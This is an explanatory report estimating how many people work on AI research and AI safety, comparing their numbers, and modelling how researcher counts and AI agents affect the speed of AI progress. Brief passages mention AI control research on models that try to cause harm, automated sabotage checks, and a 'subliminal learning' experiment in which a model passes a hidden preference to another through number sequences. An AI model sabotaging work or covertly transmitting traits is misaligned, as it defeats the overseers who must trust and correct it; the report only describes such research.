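The evidence partly supports the claim. City AM and Times Higher Education both took their figures from Digital Science, so they don't independently confirm it. At 20% annual growth, 30,000 people in 2024 would be about 43,000 in 2026. Counting only people who publish also misses some company researchers, and it may miss more of them in the US, where Stanford HAI finds that companies produce about a quarter of AI publications, compared with 18% in China.

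The comparison between countries is the weakest part. Ellis gives no totals for the US, the UK or Europe, and the UN and Dongbi study found more AI researchers in the US alone than in China. Digital Science's data better support the narrower claim that about 30,000 people in China regularly published AI research in 2024, and that the country produced as much AI research as the US, the UK and the EU combined.

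## Counting AI safety researchers

The most detailed public count of AI safety researchers, from September 2025, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTE). About 600 do technical work, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour or studying how they work inside. The other 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022, the same author counted 300 in technical work and 100 in the other areas. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, cites the 2025 total in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* but thinks the true number is "a few thousand".

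### How the 2025 count works

The author searched for organisations with Google and an AI search tool, then estimated the staff of each from its website, LinkedIn and published work. The technical list has 70 organisations and 645 full-time equivalents (FTE), or 620 FTE excluding organisations that have closed. The non-technical list has 45 organisations and 489 FTE. The author describes the staff figures as intuitive guesses.

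Some of the guesses are too high and others are too low. The nonprofit Apart Research is listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, which the author confirmed was a mistake. Removing one entry lowers the technical total to 610 or 580. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, is listed with 10 people, but one of its members put its technical staff at about 18 full-time equivalents. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge is listed with 25, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on risks from very advanced AI.

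Together, these three errors make the total about 20 to 50 FTE too high. The omissions from the lists probably matter more. The technical list has only one group in China, at Peking University, though other Chinese institutes describe their work as AI safety. The Berkeley member mainly objected that the count covered people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. Many academics do safety research without using that label. Some staff at safety organisations do other work, which pushes the count up, but the Berkeley member expected the missing academics to have a larger effect.

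The author agreed, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who spends half her time on new ways to align models and half on ordinary benchmarks. She would add 0.5 to a true FTE count but adds nothing to this list. The 2022 count had an "other" category of about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees. The 2025 list has no such category, so it may have left out some people the earlier count included.

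### How fast the field is growing

In a curve fitted to the 2025 list, technical FTE grows by 21% a year. That rate is hard to trust because the author assumed that every organisation had its present number of staff in every year since it started. This puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, when it was a new startup. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people then. The model gives about 50, which the author accepted was too high.

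This method counts no growth within an organisation after its first year, so all the growth in the curve comes from new organisations. But Google DeepMind's safety team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024.

The method also changes the 2022 estimate. The organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 add up to about 400 technical FTE, not the 300 counted at the time. Growth to the published 2025 total of 600 is then about 15% a year, compared with 26% from the published 2022 total of 300.

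The author's older model, by contrast, gave too low a number. It predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, 22% below the 620 on the new list. Some of that gap probably reflects a more thorough search rather than faster growth. Estimates for past years also rose, with the 2016 figure going from under 50 to over 100. Another reader argued that if later revisions follow the same pattern, the true technical total for 2025 is 50% to 100% higher than the current count, or between 930 and 1,240. But the change of method accounts for part of the upward revision, so that correction may be too large.

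Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Another year of 21% growth would bring the technical total to about 750.

### What the companies report

The 2025 technical list has 15 people at OpenAI. In 2026, OpenAI board member Zico Kolter testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that about 200 people at the company work on safety (The Verge Today, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). His count included the teams that build guardrails, test for dangerous capabilities, train models to follow human values, write rules for model behavior, and investigate problems.

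Both figures could be right. The 2025 count covered teams that work full time on advancing technical safety, and OpenAI's best-known team of that kind, Superalignment, had only about 20 people in 2023. OpenAI has since dissolved it, and Kolter said that other teams had taken over some of its research. Anyone making a narrow count has to track such work through every reorganisation, while a broad count includes people who mostly keep today's products from misbehaving.

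The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, according to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Mentat points out that it is unclear what counts as safety work, and that the total combines about 200 people at OpenAI with two or three at xAI. The 2025 lists have 105 people at these companies, including governance staff. Replacing these 105 with Olson's figure would raise the total for the whole field from 1,100 to about 1,400.

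Google DeepMind's safety work has also become harder to count. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe the AGI Safety and Alignment Team as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. Two years earlier, that team did much of the work on the company's framework for severe risks, but now many teams across Google contribute. The boundary was unclear even in 2024, when a team member said any headcount from 30 to 50 was defensible.

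### Fellows and trainees

Fellowships are the usual way into the field, and because they are short, they make a headcount much larger than an FTE count. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The nonprofit MATS, which runs one of the best-known programmes, is moving to three fellowships a year, and its autumn session lasts ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December (MATS, 2026). If every fellowship were full time and lasted ten weeks, the fellows would add only about 400 to 500 FTE.

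Fellows can still do important research. Anthropic reports that its fellows worked on "subliminal learning". In one experiment, a "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model.

MATS says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If that were true of every programme, the 2026 fellows alone would add 1,600 to 2,000 people, more than the 1,100 in the entire field in the 2025 count. Some fellows are counted more than once, because people often complete one fellowship and then start another, and other programmes probably place a smaller share of their fellows than MATS does. But that many trainees is still hard to reconcile with a field of 1,100, which lends some support to 80,000 Hours' higher estimate.

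The estimate of a few thousand is rough. 80,000 Hours argues that the 2025 count includes only organisations that call their work AI safety, but it doesn't list the people it would add. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* notes that some of the few thousand work on other major risks from AI, such as misuse. For 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated about 300 people, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500.

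### Counting by papers

ETO estimates that about 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022 was on safety, or roughly 24,000 of 1.2 million articles. That is about 4,000 a year. The 300 technical researchers counted in 2022 would each have had to write 13 articles a year to produce that many, so ETO must be counting the work of a much larger group. Its count probably includes a lot of general work on making AI systems reliable. The number of safety articles grew by 315% over the period (about 33% a year), compared with 121% (about 17% a year) for all AI articles.

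A newer dataset uses a stricter definition of AI safety research. A language model classified the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, putting work on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in categories separate from safety. Safety's share of papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.0% in 2022 and 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure covers 999 safety papers at ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS has not yet taken place.

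At 4.5 authors per paper, those 999 papers have about 4,500 authorships, which would be 4,500 people if each wrote one paper or 1,500 if each wrote three. Many of these people work mainly on something else, like the occasional AI authors in earlier sections. Conference counts also leave out a lot of safety work that appears in reports, preprints and blog posts. For example, whole teams work on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, but only nine of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 are about it.

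The same dataset gives the best evidence of what a list of organisations leaves out. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers with available text did. The dataset's makers think they missed about a tenth of these links, which would barely change the result. Most safety papers at these conferences now come from people whom a list of safety organisations would probably miss.

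### How heavily outnumbered safety researchers are

Many people argue that AI safety is neglected because far fewer researchers work on it than on making AI more capable. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were about 100 safety researchers and more than 100,000 capabilities researchers, or one to a thousand. The person who compiled the safety counts objected that the capabilities figure was far too high because it should include only people who advance the state of the art.

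The ratio varies about a hundredfold depending on which groups are compared. The table uses the previous section's estimates of AI researchers and frontier technical staff, and takes 80,000 Hours' "few thousand" as 3,000.

| Safety | Compared with | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 750 technical FTE | 750,000 people who publish on AI | 1 to 1,000 |
| 750 technical FTE | 240,000 FTE of AI research | 1 to 320 |
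| 3,000 people | 300,000 people who mainly do AI research | 1 to 100 |
| 373 staff at four companies | 10,000 frontier technical staff | 1 to 27 |
| 999 conference papers in 2026 | 10,980 other papers at the same conferences | 1 to 11 |

The first ratio is the least fair, because it compares full-time safety researchers with anyone who published an AI paper that year. The second counts full-time equivalents on both sides, so it is the best of these ratios for AI research as a whole, though the uncertainty in the 240,000 alone means it could be anywhere between 1 to 130 and 1 to 800. But most of those 240,000 don't work on the most capable models. Someone who trains software to find tumours in X-rays, for example, has little effect on whether those models are safe.

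For the companies that build those models, the fourth ratio is more relevant, although it compares safety staff at four companies with technical staff at ten or more. The ratio also depends heavily on which employees are in the denominator, as OpenAI's figures show. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tetley (2026), so Kolter's 200 safety staff were 4.4% of the workforce. The previous section put OpenAI's researchers at roughly 400 to 850 in 2025. The 200 safety staff equal about a quarter to a half of that number, though not all of them do research.

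OpenAI also planned to grow to about 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. If the safety staff stayed at 200, they would fall to 2.5% of the workforce, whether the new employees worked in research or sales.

### What the ratio leaves out

Some work makes models both safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers the raters prefer. 80,000 Hours lists it as a safety technique, and developers use it on most leading models. If a tenth of the 10,000 frontier staff did this kind of work and counted as safety researchers, the ratio of 1 to 27 would become about 1 to 7.

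This overlap seems to be growing. Shah and Farquhar's team used to avoid problems that were a current priority for Gemini, Google's main AI model, because those problems seemed a poor guide to future risks. Now part of the team works with Gemini developers to get the team's methods into the finished product. Papers on alignment training, which often has both aims, make up a fifth of the safety papers in the conference dataset.

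A headcount also doesn't measure differences in productivity between researchers. One reader of the 2022 count cited Price's law, a rule of thumb that half of a field's output comes from the square root of its number of contributors. By that rule, about 27 of 750 safety researchers and 490 of 240,000 AI researchers would produce half of their field's output. Among these most productive researchers, there would be about 18 AI researchers for every safety researcher, compared with 320 in the full headcount.

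The data in the 2022 count point the other way. Its author found that posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, roughly followed this formula over six months:

people with x posts = 80 ÷ x^2.3

That gives 80 people with one post, 16 with two and six with three. If twice as many people contribute, every group doubles in size, including the most productive. If both fields follow this formula, the ratio stays at 1 to 320. The formula doesn't measure the quality of the posts.

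A count of people also doesn't measure their computing power. MATS gives each fellow $8,000 a month for computing. At that rate, 750 researchers would spend $72 million a year, which is very little for a company that trains the largest models. Safety staff at such a company may have access to far more, so the gap in computing power could be wider or narrower than the gap in people. AI systems also do some safety research, such as automated checks for sabotage at Google DeepMind, and a count of people doesn't include them on either side.

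### Whether few people means neglected

80,000 Hours argues that because so few people work on AI risks, each additional person can make a bigger difference. For comparison, it notes that the Nature Conservancy, one of many environmental organisations, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees and the World Health Organization has over 8,000. Those figures include fundraisers and office staff. The comparison shows that AI safety is a small field, but not how many people it needs. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, while other hard technical problems have taken far fewer.

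The argument also assumes that the field can make good use of new people. Hiring managers say they most lack experienced researchers who can work independently and supervise others, but fellowships mainly produce junior ones. Some fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for. Relying on the ratio may therefore greatly underestimate the value of an extra mentor and greatly overestimate that of an extra beginner.

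A 2023 survey of AI researchers, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, gives more direct evidence of neglect. According to 80,000 Hours, 70% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority than it did. Most also thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. Safety made up 1.5% of papers at the three conferences in 2023, less than a fifth of its share in 2026, so researchers might answer differently now.

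## How the number of researchers affects the speed of AI progress

Ten times as many researchers would probably speed up AI progress by less than ten times, and the extra speed would fade unless the number of researchers kept growing. Economists describe both effects with one equation:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the current level of technology. For AI, it usually means algorithmic efficiency. If developers need a third as much computing power as last year to train an equally good model, A has tripled. R is the number of researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. θ is a constant that converts research into progress.

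The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets when more people work at once. Economists often call it the "stepping-on-toes" parameter because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses this term.

### A tenfold rise in researchers

If R rises tenfold overnight, the growth rate is multiplied by 10^λ:

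λ = 0.5: 10^0.5 = 3.2 times the speed

λ = 0.75: 10^0.75 = 5.6 times the speed

λ = 1: 10^1 = 10 times the speed

After that, A rises faster, ideas get harder to find and progress slows again. Progress returns to its old speed once A has risen by a factor of 10^(λ/β), which is tenfold if λ and β are equal. If A was tripling every year before the new researchers arrived, the extra speed would last about 10 months with λ and β both at 1, and about 15 months with both at 0.5.

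Steady progress therefore needs a growing number of researchers. When both growth rates are constant, the equation reduces to:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. An analyst can estimate it by dividing one growth rate by the other, but can't estimate λ and β separately from a period of steady growth. A history of steady growth that fits λ = β = 0.5 also fits λ = β = 1, but a sudden tenfold rise in researchers would make progress 3.2 times as fast in the first case and 10 times as fast in the second.

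The equation also assumes that λ is the same however many researchers there are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't hold for very large increases in the number of researchers. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, then install them, then test them. Many AI experiments similarly depend on the results of earlier ones. Trammell proposes that the tools for dividing and recombining work limit how many researchers can be useful at once. He thinks this limit has rarely mattered so far, so it is hard to estimate from past data.

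### Effective researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known evidence that they are. It found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The figure of 18 times as many researchers counts "effective researchers", which Bloom and colleagues calculate by dividing R&D spending by the average income of male American graduates. A company that spends $100 million when graduates earn $100,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, even if it employs only 400 people and spends the rest on equipment. The OECD describes this as the number of scientists the money could have hired if it had paid for nothing else. In AI, where computing is a large part of the budget, the number of effective researchers can be very different from the number of actual staff.

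Spending has an advantage over headcount as a measure of research effort because it allows for later recruits being less talented. If companies hire the best people first and pay later recruits less, each later recruit adds less to total spending. This is one reason Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1. They also point out that there is no consensus value, and that λ may be lower for a sudden expansion than for a gradual one. An analyst who applies their λ of 1 to a plain headcount would probably overstate the effect of hiring.

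If AI salaries rise faster than ordinary graduate incomes, the method overstates growth in the number of AI researchers because it counts the pay rise as extra researchers.

Chip density grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while research productivity (the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers) fell by 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of 0.2. For the US economy, β is 3.4, and the number of effective researchers has increased 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting rise in growth. If λ is 1, the return to research (λ/β) is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because companies expanded their research so much, rather than because ideas ran out unusually fast.

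According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund found the same pattern outside the US. A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* disputes the benchmark, which assumes that a constant number of researchers should produce constant percentage growth. By that measure, going from a billion transistors to two billion counts as much progress as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. The choice of benchmark doesn't affect forecasts as long as the forecaster measures A in the same way.

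### Estimates for AI software

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the return to research in AI in two ways. A return above 1 would mean that progress could keep accelerating if AI systems took over the research.

They first used the number of papers in OpenAlex as a stand-in for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimate was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the ranges were very wide.

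They then used OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models tripled. On a logarithmic scale those rates are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending:

growth in research input = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

return to research = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

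This estimate is so close to 1 that a small error in any input could move it to the other side of 1. Both methods also leave out research done elsewhere that contributes to progress. For example, language models use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, and OpenAI's staff build on academic work. Ho and Whitfill expect that including academics would raise the estimate, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the companies.

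Other published estimates share a source, so together they provide less evidence than independent estimates would. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) builds on that work and acknowledges that both papers rely heavily on estimates published by Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024.

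### Which counting errors matter

Suppose each year's count finds only half of all researchers. R^λ is then too small by a factor of 2^λ. Fitting the equation to past data gives a θ that is larger by the same factor, so the two errors cancel. The estimates of λ and β and the predicted growth don't change.

An error that grows or shrinks over time distorts the estimate much more. Suppose A doubles three times in a decade while the true number of researchers doubles twice, from 10,000 to 40,000. The return to research is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. If the count included a quarter of all researchers at the start and half at the end, perhaps because the analyst began to include engineers, the recorded number would rise from 2,500 to 20,000. That is three doublings, so the estimated return would drop to 1.

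A count that misses a growing share of researchers causes the opposite error. If companies publish less each year, a count of authors grows more slowly than the actual number of researchers, and the return to research looks too high.

Bloom and colleagues' data on chips show how large such errors can get. If only Intel's research is counted, research productivity appears to fall 347-fold instead of 18-fold, because Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. To avoid this, Bloom and colleagues included firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild. Their estimate still ranges from an 8-fold to a 26-fold fall, depending on which of a firm's research they count as chip research.

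Whether research productivity for cotton rose or fell depends on which research is counted. Spending on research into better seeds rose more than tenfold between 1969 and 2009, and the productivity of that research fell by about three-quarters. When Bloom and colleagues also included research on crop protection, spending rose only 1.7-fold and productivity increased.

In AI, too, the estimated return to research depends on which people are counted. The number of people posting computer science papers on arXiv grew by about 19% a year from 2021 to 2025, far more slowly than OpenAI's staff. If efficiency triples every year, the return to research is 6.3 when R counts only the arXiv authors and 1.3 when it counts only OpenAI's staff. Neither is a good estimate, because many of the arXiv authors don't work on AI and many of OpenAI's staff don't do research.

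The wide range of estimates for the number of AI researchers in 2026, from 120,000 to 750,000, therefore doesn't affect a forecast if the estimate is off by the same proportion every year. The range does matter when someone adds a new group to the total, such as AI systems that do research. Another 100,000 researchers would increase a workforce of 120,000 by 83%, but a workforce of 750,000 by 13%.

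### Computing power as a second input

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so R should combine people and compute. How much adding researchers helps depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more compute per researcher.

When σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, so researchers who are short of compute can make up for it by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and extra researchers soon lack the compute to test their ideas. The table shows how total research input changes when a company adds researchers but no compute, if both inputs matter equally at the start.

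| σ | Ten times the researchers | A hundred times the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

At a σ of 0.5, research input can at most double, however many people the company hires. At a σ of 1, ten times as many researchers give 3.2 times the input. An equation that leaves out compute gives the same result with a λ of 0.5, so an analyst who uses one could mistake a shortage of chips for researchers getting in each other's way.

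If σ is 1 and compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, adding researchers without adding compute yields only a third of the return. That puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from company data. They collected headcounts, wages, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. (The periods they list for the four companies add up to only 25.)

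In the baseline model, research depends on people and raw compute. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. This gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, the elasticity of substitution, which would make people and compute strong substitutes.

Their alternative model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. If a company doubles its research compute but its largest model also takes twice as much compute to train, this number stays the same. In this model, σ is estimated at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make people and experiments perfect complements.

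Both results arise because the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. The price of raw compute fell, so in the baseline model the companies were switching to the cheaper input. But AI models grew so quickly that the price of a large experiment rose faster than wages. In the alternative model, the companies were spending more on an input that had become relatively expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

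Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the models. The baseline has better data, but adding the size of the training runs to the regression completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline were correct. They got similar results in their robustness tests, including one that left out 2024, when AI systems may already have done some of the research, but those tests can't settle which model is right.

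### Problems with the headcounts and the compute data

The data cover only four companies, and the headcounts come from PitchBook, a business data company that doesn't separate researchers from product and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu argue that this causes no bias if researchers remain a constant share of employees. They are right under that condition, for the same reason that a constant undercount causes no bias.

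But the share probably wasn't constant. OpenAI was a small research organisation in 2016 and had a mass-market product by 2024, so it probably hired many people outside research. If so, the number of researchers grew more slowly than the recorded headcount, compute per researcher rose faster than the data show, and the baseline estimate of σ is too low. The effect on the alternative estimate is harder to predict, because training runs were growing over the same years.

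The compute data are even rougher. Whitfill and Wu relied on one news report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, although the two sources may define research compute differently. Again, an error in the ratio matters only if the ratio is wrong by different factors in different years.

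The fixed ratio also means that, in the alternative model, training compute appears on both sides of the regression, as a control and, divided by three, as research compute. The two cancel out, so the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount varied with relative wages when training compute is held constant. The finding that compute is a bottleneck therefore rests largely on 27 headcounts that mix researchers with other staff.

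### Avoiding the need to know σ

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote a newer paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It avoids estimating σ by assuming that companies minimise their costs, so that each input's share of spending shows how much a little more of it would add to research. R then grows at the average growth rate of staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI assistants, weighted by spending.

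They estimate that staff and experimental compute each grew about threefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. They left out the growth of AI assistants because nobody outside the companies knows how much is spent on them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months, so research input may now be growing much faster.

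Estimates of algorithmic progress are a larger source of error here than staff numbers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that not all employees are researchers, and they cite estimates of staff growth between twofold and threefold a year. If salaries are a third of research spending, assuming twofold staff growth raises the return only from 1 to 1.14. Published estimates of algorithmic progress for large models range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would put the return between 0.8 and 2.1.

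Cunningham and colleagues use the return to ask whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that better AI systems speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Gaining one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which requires about 15% more research input if the return is 1. In that case, progress is self-sustaining only if each point makes research at least 15% more productive.

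Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. They base this on the fourfold boost that Anthropic's staff reported from using Claude and the index's 16-point rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

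However, whether 9% falls short of the 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. Assuming that staff grows twofold instead of threefold lowers the threshold only to 13.5%. A better measure of algorithmic progress would therefore help answer the question more than a better count of researchers would.

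### Whether a few exceptional researchers matter more

The 1% of scientific authors who publish every year wrote or co-wrote 87% of the most-cited papers. If AI progress depends on a similarly small group, a plain headcount, which treats all researchers as equal, may seem like the wrong measure.

The total number of researchers can still be useful when some are much more productive than others. Suppose 1,000 researchers produce 100 units of progress a year, and the best ten produce half of it. Doubling the workforce with the same mix of talent doubles the output to 200 units. The equation still works because θ includes average productivity.

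It fails when the new people differ from the old ones. If all the exceptional researchers already work in the field, another 1,000 people would be like the other 990 and would add about 51 units. Doubling the headcount would then raise output by only 51%, the same increase that a λ of 0.59 would produce if the new researchers were as talented as the existing ones. In a field that hires as quickly as AI, a low λ could therefore reflect a shortage of talent as well as duplicated work.

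Spending data correct for this only if pay matches productivity. In the example, each of the ten best researchers produces 99 times as much as an ordinary one. If they earn only ten times as much, hiring another 1,000 ordinary researchers raises the wage bill by 92% but output by only 51%.

The total number of researchers can matter even if only the very best work counts, because a larger group is more likely to include someone extraordinary. If research output followed the formula for Alignment Forum posts in the previous section, ten times as many people would make the top contributor's expected output about six times as large. This rough estimate assumes that newcomers are as likely to be exceptional as the people already there, and it relies on posts, which are a poor measure of important ideas.

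Exceptional researchers can also make less progress together if they are too alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A company could therefore gain less than expected from hiring many brilliant people with the same training, and this would not show up in its headcount or spending.

Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether advances in AI software keep coming from the same people. If they do, the number of researchers could double without much effect on progress, and the departure of a few people could slow a company down considerably. Their departure would slow the whole field much less if they joined a competitor.

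## Counting AI systems as researchers

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, now work more hours than human researchers at some leading companies, but those hours greatly overstate what the agents add to research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. That is as many hours a week as 126,000 full-time employees work, yet Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, reports no sustained doubling in the speed of its AI progress.

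Forecasters who want to add AI systems to the research workforce need to count them in researcher-equivalents. One researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that adds as much to research output as one human researcher. Nobody has measured this directly, so in most scenarios forecasters start from computing power and convert it into researcher-equivalents.

### From computing power to digital workers

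The usual conversion counts tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes:

digital workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens in a human workday

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, published the best-known worked example, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, in 2025. It estimates OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. The first is based on computing capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for 10^25 calculations a day. GPT-5, its main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second is based on usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each that is 16 trillion tokens. Business customers who connect to the model directly add perhaps a quarter, for a total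 of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion.

For the human workday, Epoch AI assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that comes to 240,000 tokens:

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 = about 80 million workers

This result assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI also converted tokens to workers based on finished work. In tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour workday equals 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI has the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two conversions gives a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

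The number of automated researchers may be near the bottom of that range. According to the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Anthropic spent about $22 an hour on each automated researcher in one experiment, which would buy at most about a million tokens. Eight hours of work would use up to 8 million tokens, the top of Epoch AI's range for token use. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would support about 2.4 million workers.

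Some forecasters skip tokens and divide computing power by an estimate of what the human brain does. At 10^15 calculations a second per brain, OpenAI's chips come to only about 100,000 workers, one-seventieth of the median. (Epoch AI describes the gap as 500-fold, which doesn't match its own figures.)

The result also depends on which tokens go into the formula. Agents reread their instructions and earlier work at almost every step. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, more than 85% of agents' tokens come from text that the system has already processed and stored (Tom's Hardware, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*). Counting every token processed there, instead of only the new ones, would make the estimated workforce more than six times too large.

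### From digital workers to researcher-equivalents

Most of OpenAI's 7 million digital workers would be answering customers' questions. The *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projects that a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run AI research assistants by the end of 2027. OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models in 2025, so 6% of the total would be about 14% of the share that runs models, or about 950,000 workers.

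The next adjustment is for quality. If a day of AI work added a tenth as much to research as a day of human work, 950,000 workers would equal 95,000 researcher-equivalents, and if it added a hundredth as much, they would equal 9,500. Both fractions are guesses, and this adjustment matters more than any hardware estimate.

Forecasters need to adjust for speed only when they start from the number of copies. A million copies that think 50 times as fast as a person do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed. A token count already includes speed, because faster copies produce more tokens.

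The share of research tasks that AI can do is harder to include in the count. Multiplying the count by that share would be wrong, because research also requires tasks that AI can't do, and extra agents don't help with those.

### Three claims and their human baselines

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, coined the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the passage that *Counting AGIs* quotes, he expects the chips that train a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Every million copies would therefore do the thinking of 10 to 100 million people. A country is a vague baseline, but for biology the essay compares AI-assisted progress with what human biologists would achieve alone. Amodei predicts that 50 to 100 years of their progress could take 5 to 10 years,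 about a tenfold speed-up. He says progress would not be faster, even with so many geniuses, because experiments, data collection and human institutions take time.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, compares progress at a single fictional company, OpenBrain, with how fast its own staff would progress without AI. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a coding agent, which the scenario treats as equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million at normal speed. But the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because other parts of research slow progress. The *Compute Forecast* projects about a million copies of a superintelligent AI running at 50 times human speed at the end of 2027.

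These speeds also depend on how fast people are assumed to think. The *Compute Forecast* equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies that people think at 10 words a second. With Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute, or 6.3 a second, the same AI would be 79 times as fast as a person.

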